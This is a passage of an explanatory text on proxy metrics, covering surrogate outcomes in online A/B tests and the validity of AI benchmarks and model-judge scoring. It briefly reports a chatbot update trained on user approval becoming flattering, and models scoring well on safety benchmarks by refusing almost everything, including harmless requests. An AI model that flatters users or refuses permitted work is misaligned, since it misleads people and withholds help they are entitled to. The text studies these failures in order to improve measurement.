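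## Product experiments: short-term metrics for long-term outcomes

OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update showed how users reacted at first, but not how they would feel about the model later. Streaming services, online shops and social networks have the same problem with almost every change they make, because their A/B tests last days or weeks but they care about effects over months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard problem as using a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how many people will use a service daily in six months. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and statisticians have used their records to study proxies in unusual detail.

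Suppose a video service wants to test a new way of ranking its recommendations. Its main metric, which companies often call the *north star*, is retention, the share of subscribers who stay. Subscribers may take months to cancel, and most changes affect retention so little that chance differences between the test groups hide the effect. The service therefore measures something that responds within days, such as hours watched. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (2023) points out that finishing tests sooner also lets a team try more ideas. Retention is itself only a proxy for what subscribers need, since people sometimes keep paying for a service they hardly use, but it reflects a decision to go on paying, which hours watched do not.

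Medical researchers faced this problem first. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cancer trials that measure tumour size because survival takes too long to observe. A short-term measure used this way is called a *surrogate outcome*, and much of the theory that online companies use comes from the statistics of clinical trials.

### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition under which a surrogate can stand in for the real outcome. For people with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome must not depend on which treatment they received:

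W ⊥ Y | S

Here W is the treatment (the new or the old ranking), Y is the long-term outcome (retention) and S is the surrogate (hours watched). The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". If the condition holds, then among people who watched ten hours in the first week, those with the new ranking are as likely to be subscribers in six months as those with the old one, and the same is true for every other number of hours.

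The condition fails if the treatment also affects the long-term outcome other than through the short-term metric. Athey and colleagues mention that smaller school classes may raise pupils' later earnings through skills that test scores do not capture. Similarly, a new ranking could increase viewing hours and also leave people feeling that they had wasted their evening.

The surrogacy assumption can fail even when the whole effect passes through the surrogate, as Bernard explains in *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*. This happens when an unobserved cause affects both the surrogate and the outcome. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of free time among a streaming service's users. People with a lot of it watch more and are also less likely to cancel.

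Suppose the new ranking adds exactly one hour a week to everyone's viewing. Among users who watched ten hours, those with the new ranking would have watched nine under the old one. On average, they therefore have less free time than those with the old ranking and are more likely to cancel. The two groups differ in retention even though they watched the same number of hours.

Ignoring free time also makes viewing time look like a better proxy for retention than it is. Suppose subscribers who watch an extra hour a week are 2 percentage points more likely to stay, and 1.5 of those points come from having more free time. A ranking that adds an hour of viewing doesn't give anyone more free time, so it raises retention by only 0.5 points. An analyst who compared heavy and light viewers would forecast four times the real benefit.

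### The surrogate index

One short-term measure will rarely carry the whole effect of a treatment, so Athey and colleagues combine several. Their *surrogate index* is the long-term outcome that an analyst would predict for a person from the short-term measures S and from facts X that the treatment cannot have changed, such as age:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The analyst learns this prediction from older records that include the long-term outcome. The analyst then calculates the index for each person in the new experiment and compares the two groups' averages.

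For class size, the outcome might be finishing high school and the surrogates might be scores in mathematics and reading. Suppose that in older school records each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.4-point higher chance of finishing, and each extra point in reading with a 0.2-point higher chance. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect is

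0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4 percentage points.

(These numbers are invented.) The weights come from the data, so nobody has to decide by intuition how much each test matters.

The estimate is right if three assumptions hold. The treatment must be unconfounded, which random assignment ensures. The surrogates must together satisfy Prentice's condition. The older records must also be comparable with the new experiment, meaning that the same short-term results lead to the same long-term outcome in both. Athey and colleagues show that Prentice's condition cannot be tested when the treatment is in one dataset and the long-term outcome is in the other, which is usually the case.

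Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a job-training experiment at four sites in California, whose long-term results they already had. They set aside those results for Riverside, learned the index from the other three sites, and used the programme's first six quarters to predict its effect on employment over nine years. The prediction was close to the actual effect, and its standard errors were 35% smaller than those from direct measurement. They hope researchers will build a library of indices that have passed such tests.

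Unlike a training course, a new ranking usually stays in place after a company launches it, so it goes on affecting users after the short test is over. This violates Prentice's condition. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) looked for violations in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If Prentice's condition and comparability both held, and the relationship were linear, the effect of a change would develop over time in the same way as the metric. The two patterns differed by more than chance would plausibly explain (p = 0.00002).

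Hartog and colleagues propose learning from whole experiments rather than individual users. To predict a change's effect on day 55, their method finds the past experiments whose effects over the first 20 days were most similar to that change's, then checks how those effects developed. The method outperformed simplified versions of the surrogate index on DoorDash's data. They could not compare it with the original version, which requires records of individual users.

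### The surrogate paradox

Violations of these assumptions can do worse than make an estimate too large. Suppose the new ranking suits 80% of users, who watch 10% more and cancel no more or less often than before. The other 20% dislike it. They watch 5% less, and their retention falls by 3 percentage points. If both groups started with the same viewing time, the overall changes are

engagement: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × (−5%) = +7%

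retention: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6 points

A service with ten million subscribers would have a large rise in viewing but lose 60,000 subscribers. This is an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and people with a better surrogate generally have a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Bibaut and Kallus's team describe a very similar case, in which a change strongly engages people who were unlikely to leave but slightly puts off people who were already close to leaving.

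*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

1. People with higher values of the surrogate do at least as well on the outcome.
2. The treatment does not reduce the share of people above any level of the surrogate.
3. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment does not make the outcome worse.

The example breaks condition 2. Suppose everybody used to watch ten hours a week, and now 80% watch eleven and 20% watch nine and a half. The average has risen to 10.7 hours, but the share of people who watch more than 9.8 hours has dropped from 100% to 80%. An analyst who looked at the whole distribution would notice this.

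Real users start with very different habits, so some light viewers who now watch more can take the place of others who now watch less, and condition 2 may appear to hold. If condition 1 also holds and retention still falls, condition 3 must fail. Condition 3 involves the long-term outcome, so nobody can check it in a short experiment.

### Correlation between users and correlation between treatments

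Companies often choose a proxy because users who score highly on it also stay longer. In a Netflix blog post, *Improve Your Next Experiment by Learning Better Proxy Metrics From Past Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) use clickbait to show why this is weak evidence that raising the proxy will improve retention. Keen users click a lot and keep their subscriptions, so clicks and retention are positively correlated across users. But making titles more misleading raises clicks and drives people away, while making them plainer does the opposite, so a company that chose titles by clicks would choose ones that lower retention.

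Comparing treatments directly can also mislead. An analyst might plot each past experiment's effect on clicks against its effect on retention and check whether the points slope upwards. But both effects are measured on the same users. If the group with the new titles happens to contain more keen users, its clicks and retention will both look better, even if the titles did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this by shuffling the records of who received which version. No treatment then has any effect, but the plot will still show a strong relationship.

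The size of this error appears in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024). With n users in each experiment, split equally between two versions, the expected result is

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + (4 / n) × covariance between users.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the covariance of the true effects is −1 and the covariance between users is 250,000. With a million users per experiment, the last term is +1, which cancels the −1 and makes the measured effects seem unrelated. With four million users, the last term shrinks to +0.25 and the sum is −0.75, so the analyst can see most of the real conflict. Running more experiments of the original size would not help, because the last term would still be +1 and the analyst would only get a more precise estimate of the incorrect sum, zero.

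Analysts can avoid the error without larger experiments by randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves, then measuring the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on retention in the other. A surplus of keen users in one half then doesn't affect the measurement in the other, so a relationship that remains across many experiments must come from the treatments.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

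A good proxy has to agree with the main metric and also has to be sensitive, so that a real improvement stands out from the noise in a short test. These qualities tend to conflict. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine them in one number, the correlation between the effect that an experiment measures on the proxy and the true effect on the main metric:

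quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

The term r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the main metric. "Noise" is the variance of the error in measuring the effect on the proxy in one experiment, and "signal" is how much the true effects on the proxy vary between experiments.

The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment, because noise falls as an experiment grows. The table compares two proxies using invented values. Clicks are sensitive but agree only moderately with retention, while return visits agree well with it but are noisy.

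| Proxy | r | Noise / signal, small test | Quality, small test | Noise / signal, test ten times as large | Quality, large test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.044 | 0.59 |
| Return visits | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

Clicks are the better proxy for the small test, and return visits are better for the large one. The same approach can weight a mixture of proxies, and it avoids giving heavy weights to two that largely duplicate each other. Tripuraneni and colleagues tried it on 307 experiments from a recommendation system and found that their mixtures did well against several simpler choices. They assume that a new experiment resembles the past ones, and they acknowledge that this assumption will not suit every application.

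The calculation of r first removes the error that the two measurements share. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, argues that removing it can lead a company to choose a worse proxy. Suppose the true covariance with the main metric is 1.0 for candidate A and 0.8 for candidate B, and the shared error adds 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B. A then leads by 2.0 to 1.2. Subtracting the error gives the correct values, but it shrinks A's lead from 0.8 to 0.2 while the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same. The company would need sixteen times as many experiments to rank A first as reliably as before.

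The argument depends on the better proxy having more shared error. Provenzano found this pattern in data from the online shop Zalando, which covered 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies. Ranking the proxies by shared error gave a correlation of 0.65 with a ranking free of that error. In simulations based on these data, uncorrected measurements put two candidates in the right order 81.7% of the time. The most thorough correction lowered this to 64.3%, while a mild correction that adjusted only for noise in the proxy raised it to 85.4%.

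Zalando's main metric is exceptionally noisy, with real effects accounting for only about a tenth of the variation between experiments. Suppose a company mostly tests things like clickbait, where the short-term metric and the long-term outcome are related one way across users and the opposite way across treatments. Shared error would then favour the wrong candidate metrics, and the company would be right to remove it. A company can find out which situation it is in by comparing the two halves of each experiment's users.

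Netflix has also compared proxies by the decisions they lead to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) used 123 past experiments to estimate how much each rule for launching changes would have added to the main metric in total. Netflix adopted a new mixture of metrics after it did better than the existing proxy. This approach suits a company that only has to choose what to launch, since a proxy can be wrong about the size of an effect and still lead to the right choice.

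### How well surrogates worked at Netflix

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked whether Netflix could have stopped its tests early. The 200 tests covered 1,098 versions of its personalisation algorithms. For each version, the researchers predicted a metric's 63-day average from its first 14 days, then compared the resulting decision with one based on all 63 days.

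| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same statistical conclusion at 14 and 63 days | About 95% |
| Launches chosen at 14 days that the 63-day result supported (precision) | 79% |
| Launches supported at 63 days that the 14-day prediction also chose (recall) | 65% |
| Launches chosen at 14 days that were clearly harmful at 63 days | None |

The 95% agreement overstates how well the index predicts long-term results. Around 79% of the 63-day results showed no statistically significant effect, so a rule that called every change insignificant would have agreed about 79% of the time without using any data. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day period whose average the index had to predict. Precision and recall are more informative, and they show that the short test missed about a third of the worthwhile launches.

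Zhang and colleagues still think shorter tests are worthwhile. At a recall of 65%, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find as many good changes (1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.53), and cutting each test from two months to two weeks could make room for up to 300% more. The calculation assumes that Netflix has enough further ideas as good as the ones it already tests, and that extra tests cost little. The absence of harmful launches is reassuring for this kind of change, but 63 days is short compared with how long many people keep a subscription, and the study covers one company and one type of algorithm.

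### What companies do, and where they distrust their proxies

Sigerson and colleagues' account of industry practice comes from a one-day workshop, where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities spent eight hours revising a list of statements that the organisers had drafted. The authors include employees of Netflix, Google, Meta, Pinterest and Uber. The account is a good guide to what specialists believe but weaker evidence on whether they are right, because companies keep much of their data private and some participants had helped to develop the methods under discussion.

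Experiments typically last between three days and three months, depending on the business. A social network can learn something in less than a week, while a travel site must wait longer for bookings. At least seven platforms also run some experiments on single features for three months or more. Everyone agreed that the outcomes companies care about most take too long to observe in an ordinary experiment. Managers therefore estimate long-term effects from the short-term ones and weigh them alongside costs and benefits the metrics leave out.

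The simplest and most common projection is the *autosurrogate*, which is the short-term effect on the metric the company wants to improve in the long term, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. Participants found it hard to improve on. They mostly judged it by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term effect would, which is easier than predicting the size of that effect. It works badly for rare events such as travel bookings, for completely new products, and for revenue that a company can raise now by annoying its customers.

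Most participants thought that changes rarely help in the short term and harm in the long term, or the reverse. But the size of an effect often changes over time. A notification badge at Pinterest increased daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. At the radio service Pandora, the effects of advertising after a year could be more than twice those at two months.

Reversals do occur in certain areas, such as games that squeeze players for money and then lose them, and some tests of prices. Changes to the quality of content are another, and Sigerson and colleagues collect several examples:

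| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | People spent less time on the site | After a year, they spent more |
| Facebook stopped using some quality measures, including one against clickbait, for a random group | After a month, activity was higher on most metrics | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than without the change |

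In all three cases, a manager who judged by the early result would have made the wrong choice. Sigerson and colleagues think that changes to chatbots may raise similar problems, and an update that makes a chatbot more flattering seems comparable to clickbait. Participants suspected that researchers publish reversals more often than ordinary results because reversals are more interesting. But companies usually stop experiments that go badly at first, so their records rarely show whether a bad start would have led to a good result. Systematic evidence on how often effects reverse is still scarce.

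Participants distrusted surrogate indices learned from ordinary user records instead of experiments, mainly because of hidden causes like free time. A 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora supports their concern, because it showed that estimates from a range of non-experimental methods were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. An index learned from user records can also seem more certain than it is, because its margin of error covers chance but not hidden causes. Two organisations nevertheless reported that these indices usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-term outcome.

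Participants generally preferred a simple proxy that people understand to a complicated index, even if the proxy was somewhat less accurate. When a number goes up, managers want to know why, and they stop trusting it if nobody can tell them.

They also worried about using a proxy outside the setting where it had worked. An index learned from notification tests can be very misleading for a change in ranking. Goodhart's law applies here too. Suppose past experiments show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but day-7 activity would then no longer predict day-60 activity.

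Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. These experiments are expensive because the company has to maintain two versions of its product and withhold improvements from some users. Even a few are enough to check whether a proxy leads to good decisions, but learning a new index from experiments takes many more.

### Blending a proxy with the main metric

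Sometimes a company can measure its main metric during the experiment, only not very precisely. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, recommends using both:

blend = a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the main metric)

The weight a on the proxy lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the experiment grows. Chou estimated the best weights from 15 Netflix experiments with 50 test versions, using clicks as the proxy and a later step that Chou calls plays as the main metric. Clicks changed significantly in about 60% of the versions and plays in only about 25%. With fewer than about two million users per version, the best blend was clicks alone. At five million, the median size, it was 52% clicks and 48% plays, and at 25 million it was about 90% plays.

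Chou's simulations also show that a poor proxy can lead to more errors in larger experiments. A larger experiment detects smaller effects on clicks, including those of changes that have no effect on plays. A company that launched every change with a statistically significant increase in clicks would therefore launch more of these useless changes as its experiments grew. If it tested plays alone, the chance of launching a useless change would stay at the level it chose, usually 5%, whatever the experiment's size.

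At Netflix, the blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every size. Clicks alone also beat plays alone at every size, so an imperfect proxy can be more useful than a noisy version of the right metric. These returns come from a statistical model that assumes normally distributed effects, not from launching changes both ways. Plays are also only a step towards long-term engagement, and blending cannot correct for what plays miss.

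### Groups for whom the proxy is wrong

These methods could all miss the 20% of users in the earlier example, because they work with averages. Medical researchers have the same concern about surrogates such as tumour response, and *Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework* (2026) offers a way to find groups of patients for whom a surrogate works better or worse.

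*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) presents a similar tool for online experiments. It divides users into groups and labels a group *fragile* if the proxy effect in that group has the opposite sign to the long-term effect on all users. Amudala tested it in simulated experiments using public data from an advertising trial and a short-video service. On average, 13% of groups were fragile in the advertising data and 68% in the video data. Even so, decisions based on the best proxy matched those based on the long-term outcome in 98.4% of cases on average.

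That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the long-term effect was positive in all 50 simulated advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video experiments. A company that launched everything without looking at data would have done equally well. The high figure for video may also be partly noise, because Amudala divided the service's roughly 7,200 users into five groups. PROXIMA also chose the same proxies as a simple correlation did.

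PROXIMA's definition of a fragile group can also miss the people who are harmed. In the example with the new ranking, overall retention falls, so PROXIMA would flag the 80% who watch more and stay subscribed, but not the 20% who are leaving, because their viewing falls too. Amudala chose this definition to match a manager's decision about whether to launch a change for everyone. To find out who is harmed, an analyst would have to compare each group's proxy with its own long-term outcome, which takes a long experiment with enough people in every group.

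Sigerson and colleagues point out that short experiments include too many very active users and leave out anyone who does not open the app during the test. A service that tests its new ranking for a week would learn little about subscribers who watch once a month, who may be the closest to cancelling.

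## How to check a proxy and state what it leaves out

A company like Netflix can check a proxy against hundreds of its own past experiments. People who build benchmarks for language models rarely have such records, and most never compare their scores with anything more realistic. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. For each benchmark, 29 experts recorded how its builders defined, tested and scored the ability they wanted to measure.

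| What the builders did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Used exact matching for at least some answers | 81.3% |
| Used human ratings for at least some answers | 13.0% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark measures what they intended | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

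Exact matching counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the one in the key. This suits multiple-choice questions, but a summary that Ana might find useful would score zero unless it repeated the reference word for word.

The 53.4% is a generous figure because the reviewers accepted quite weak evidence, such as a builder's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs did. Fewer than a third of the builders made the comparison with a more realistic setting, which is closer to checking a proxy against a criterion.

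These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a different review, which covered 84 academic and industry papers on evaluation. Of these, 83% included technical measures and 30% included measures centred on people, but only 15% included both. A reader can check a technical measure against people's experience only if somebody has collected both for the same system, so most of these papers don't allow that check.

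### What the reviewers recommend

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and tried them on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems.

| Recommendation | What it involves | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | State what it covers and excludes, and measure its parts separately | Clear definition, but one score for reading and reasoning together |
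| Measure only that ability | Rule out other causes of failure, such as a strict answer format | Slips in arithmetic can look like failures of reasoning |
| Choose representative tasks | Sample from the whole range of possible tasks | Varied problems, but no reworded versions |
| Admit the limits of reused data | Explain the weaknesses of any older dataset | Does not apply, since all the problems were new |
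| Prepare for leaked answers | Keep some tasks secret | No secret tasks, and models do worse on similar new problems |
| Use statistics | Report the uncertainty of every main score | Several runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Find out why models fail | None |
| Justify the benchmark | Explain why the tasks represent the ability | Compares itself with other maths datasets, but says little about reasoning in general |

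They concluded that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths, but they were less comfortable with treating it as a measure of logical reasoning. Whether the benchmark is good enough therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

Unrepresentative tasks can be hard to notice. AIME, a maths competition that developers often use to test models, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score would therefore be a poor guide to how it handles large numbers.

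Most of the recommendations concern whether a benchmark measures the ability in its name, which may not be the ability people need. The voicemail app's word accuracy would do well on nearly all of them, because it is clearly defined and a careful developer could collect representative recordings, keep some of them secret and report error bars. Only the error analysis would be likely to reveal the problem, because someone looking at the mistranscribed words would notice that some were digits in phone numbers. Reading a few dozen failures is also one of the easiest recommendations to follow.

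### Starting from the claim

Psychologists have several names for the ways a test can fall short, and researchers have recently adapted these terms to AI. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start with the claim someone wants to make and then ask what evidence it needs.

The further a claim goes beyond what a test measured, the stronger the evidence for it has to be. Suppose a model accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Modest evidence is enough to conclude that it can also answer the linear algebra questions in a textbook, because its answers can be observed and the task is fairly similar to the test. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert requires stronger evidence, because mathematical reasoning is an abstract quality, or *construct*, that nobody can observe directly and that covers much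 more than solving set problems.

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five forms of validity. For a customer service agent with a high pass rate, they lead to questions like these:

- **Content validity:** Do the test conversations cover the requests that customers make?
- **Criterion validity:** Does the pass rate predict a measure that people already trust, such as how many customers come back with the same problem?
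- **Construct validity:** Does the pass rate reflect all of good service, and nothing else?
- **External validity:** Would the result be similar with other customers or in another language?
- **Consequential validity:** What happens when people act on the score?

Consequential validity is the least familiar of these in AI, but it can matter a great deal. The European Union's AI Act mentions benchmarks as one indicator of whether a model poses a systemic risk, and developers of such models have more legal duties. If a benchmark measures risk badly, those duties may fall on the wrong companies.

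Salaudeen and colleagues object to discarding a measurement just because it fails to support the most ambitious claim made for it. For example, a pass rate that is useless as a measure of good service may still predict next month's pass rate very well.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the traditional names for two ways construct validity can fail. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the score covers only part of the quality being measured, as when a check of the final order ignores how often the customer had to repeat themselves. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something other than that quality affects the score, as when a model judge gives extra credit for fluent or lengthy replies. Evaluators need to add another measure to fix the first problem and change the existing measure to fix the second.

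*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) recommends debating what a concept means separately from how to measure it. Any customer can help decide what counts as good service, even though few could judge the design of a scoring program. Customers don't get that chance when evaluators go straight from a vague idea to a dataset.

### Learning the needs from the people concerned

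A case in Northeastern University's *Beyond Accuracy* shows how much difference this conversation can make. Pregnancy Justice, an American legal advocacy group, tracks cases in which prosecutors charge people with crimes related to pregnancy, birth or pregnancy loss. Researchers built a classifier that picks out news articles for the group's staff to review each week. About two in five of these articles were irrelevant. This alarmed the researchers, who tried three ways to reduce the number.

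Retraining the classifier on the staff's weekly labels cut its false positive rate from 55% to 10%, largely because the original training articles had lacked words like "midwives" that appear in real cases. The researchers then tried more sophisticated language models. The best had a false positive rate of 7%, compared with 12% for the retrained classifier in the same comparison, but took 31 to 105 times as long to run. The researchers and Pregnancy Justice decided that the improvement did not justify the extra computing and emissions.

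The third idea was to send only articles that the classifier was very confident were relevant. This would remove more irrelevant articles but miss some relevant ones. When the researchers explained the trade-off, the staff replied that they wanted the false positives, because articles about related policy debates and criminal cases helped them understand the context for prosecutors' charges.

The false positive rate was a reasonable proxy for wasted reading time, but the researchers had assumed that every article outside the definition was a waste. A few minutes' discussion corrected this assumption, which more test data would not have exposed. The case involved a single team, and nobody measured whether the additional articles led to better advocacy, so it doesn't show that false positives are harmless in general. The staff probably valued articles close to their subject and would have had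 little use for football results. Labeling each article as a relevant case, useful background, or neither might have worked better, because the researchers could then have removed only the useless articles.

Users' stated preferences are not always a good guide to their needs, as their fondness for flattering chatbots showed. Here the staff could explain what they did with the extra articles, which is better evidence than a thumbs-up. An evaluator can also ask other users what they do with the output, how they find out when it is wrong, and what they do then.

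Liao and Xiao suggest that when users are hard to reach, experts who know them well could work through a system as the users would. This borrows from the *cognitive walkthrough*, an established method for finding faults in software designs. This approach is better at revealing faults than at estimating how common they are.

Once the needs are clear, it often helps to choose pairs of proxies that catch opposite mistakes. For example, a model can do well on benchmarks that test whether it refuses dangerous requests by refusing almost everything, so other researchers built benchmarks for *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models with high scores on the first kind of benchmark tended to have low scores on the second, so a buyer who saw only one score could easily choose an unhelpful or unsafe model. A shop could pair the share of improper refunds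 its agent blocks with the share of proper refunds it refuses.

### Level, ranking and change

People use the same score to support different claims, and a proxy may be good enough for one of them and not for another. It helps to write the score as

proxy score = result on the criterion + gap.

A claim about the **level**, such as that an agent handles 78% of conversations properly, is true only if the gap is close to zero or the evaluator knows its size and subtracts it.

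A claim about the **ranking**, such as that agent A is better than agent B, can hold even when automatic scores are far from human ones, as long as the gap is similar for both agents. Suppose A scores 78% automatically and 65% with human reviewers, and B scores 74% and 63%. The automatic scores are badly inflated but put the agents in the right order. If B's human score were 68%, the gap would be 13 points for A and only 6 for B, and the automatic scores would rank the worse agent higher.

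A proxy can support a claim about the **direction of a change**, such as that the latest update improved the agent, even if there is a gap between the proxy and what people need, as long as the update doesn't change that gap. Two versions of one agent usually share most of their quirks, so a proxy can often detect a change even when it is a poor measure of how good the agent is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly allows for benchmarks that respond to a meaningful change in a model but are unsuitable as a label for a broad capability.

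The exception is an update that developers designed to raise the proxy. A higher score then quite likely reflects a change in the gap between the proxy and what people need, as it did when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval. A team that watches a number every day and works to improve it has less reason to trust it than an outsider who only reads it.

The claims also need different evidence. A human check of one agent can establish a level. To establish that a proxy ranks agents correctly, an evaluator needs both proxy and human scores for several agents. The comparisons of simulated and human customers each used a single agent, so they could not settle that question. To establish that a proxy gets the direction of a change right, the evaluator needs both scores for several past updates.

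*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) carefully checks rankings. Developers often test models in smaller languages with machine translations of MMLU, a large English benchmark of school and university subjects. The study used 29 models to compare these translations with tests that people had written in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian.

Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.51 to 0.89. Without ties, a tau of 0.51 means the two tests put about three out of four pairs of models in the same order, and 0.89 means about 19 out of 20. Agreement was highest when the local test covered similar school subjects and lowest for SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events.

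Even the high figures could be misleading, because the models ranged from very small to very large. Almost any test will rank most large models above most small ones, so two tests can agree well without measuring the same thing. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the translated score still helped predict the local score after accounting for each model's size and reading ability in the language. The translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation in scores on a set of Swedish entrance and professional exams, but they could not distinguish its contribution for SwedishFacts from chance.

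The method is worth copying, but with only 29 models, the size of these effects is uncertain. For the Swedish exams, the plausible range is 3.8% to 25.3%. SwedishFacts was also the only test without multiple-choice answers, so its format may explain part of the difference.

The criterion should also be as independent of the proxy as possible. Benchmarks can agree because they share a format, and Desai and colleagues found this most clearly in benchmarks graded by a model judge. When two model judges agree about an agent, they may simply be giving high scores to the same style. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than a judge's agreement with people who have checked what happened to the order.

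### Correcting an automatic score with a human sample

Human reviewers are too slow to check everything, but they can check a random sample, which an evaluator can use to correct the automatic score for the rest. Suppose a shop has 2,000 conversations between its service agent and customers. A model judge passes or fails each one. Reviewers also check a random 200 and look up each order afterwards to see whether the agent did what it promised.

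The judge passes 78% of the 1,800 conversations that only it has scored. In the sample of 200, it passes 77% and the reviewers pass 64%. The judge is therefore too generous by about 13 points, and the corrected estimate is

78 − (77 − 64) = 65%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists with a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. They note that survey statisticians already knew this simplest version as the *difference estimator*. If the judge is inaccurate, the corrected estimate is still right on average, but less precise.

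The precision depends on how often the judge and the reviewers disagree. Let *f* be the judge's verdict on a conversation and *y* the reviewers' verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *N* is the number of conversations that only the judge has scored, and *n* is the size of the human sample. The variance of the estimate is

var(f)/N + var(y − f)/n,

and its square root is the standard error.

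Suppose the judge passes a conversation that the reviewers fail in 19% of the sample, and the reverse happens in 6%. The difference y − f is then −1 in 19% of cases, +1 in 6% and 0 in the rest. Its mean is −0.13, and its variance is 0.25 − 0.13² = 0.233. The first term of the formula is 0.172/1,800, or about 0.0001, and the second is 0.233/200, or about 0.0012. The standard error is 3.55 points.

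The reviewers' 200 verdicts alone would have given an estimate of 64% with a standard error of 3.39 points. Adding the 1,800 automatic scores made the estimate slightly less precise, because the judge disagrees with the reviewers so often that its scores add more noise than information.

If a better judge wrongly passes only 5% of conversations and wrongly fails 1%, the reviewers' pass rate in the sample is 73% and the corrected estimate is 74%. Its standard error falls to 1.97 points, compared with 3.14 for the human sample alone.

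An evaluator would prefer a method that uses a good judge fully and largely ignores a bad one. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, achieve this by giving the automatic scores a weight *w*:

estimate = human average + w × (judge's average on the 1,800 − judge's average on the 200)

w = cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × var(f))

A weight of 0 uses only the human sample, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. The covariance, cov(y, f), measures how much the two verdicts vary together. For the poor judge it is 0.087, which gives a weight a little over 0.45. For the better judge the weight is about 0.83.

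| Method | Poor judge: estimate and standard error | Better judge: estimate and standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 78%, 0.98 points | 78%, 0.98 points |
| Human sample alone | 64%, 3.39 points | 73%, 3.14 points |
| Corrected score | 65%, 3.55 points | 74%, 1.97 points |
| Weighted correction | 64.5%, 3.09 points | 73.8%, 1.83 points |

The weighted version should do at least as well as the human sample alone, except for small errors in estimating the weight. The poor judge's 1,800 verdicts are equivalent to about 40 more human reviews, and the better judge's are equivalent to more than 350.

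The automatic scores in the first row of the table are the most misleading because they have the smallest standard error but the largest actual error. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found the same problem in machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* They calculated ranges that should have contained the true difference between two translation systems 95% of the time. When they used scores from one model judge alone, the ranges were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Correcting the scores with a human sample brought this close to 95%.

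Gao and colleagues also worked out how much human effort a metric can save. When automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human reviews saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the automatic and human results. A correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the reviews, and a correlation of 0.9 saves about four fifths. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore less useful than it may seem, but even a mediocre metric has some value as long as people keep checking it.

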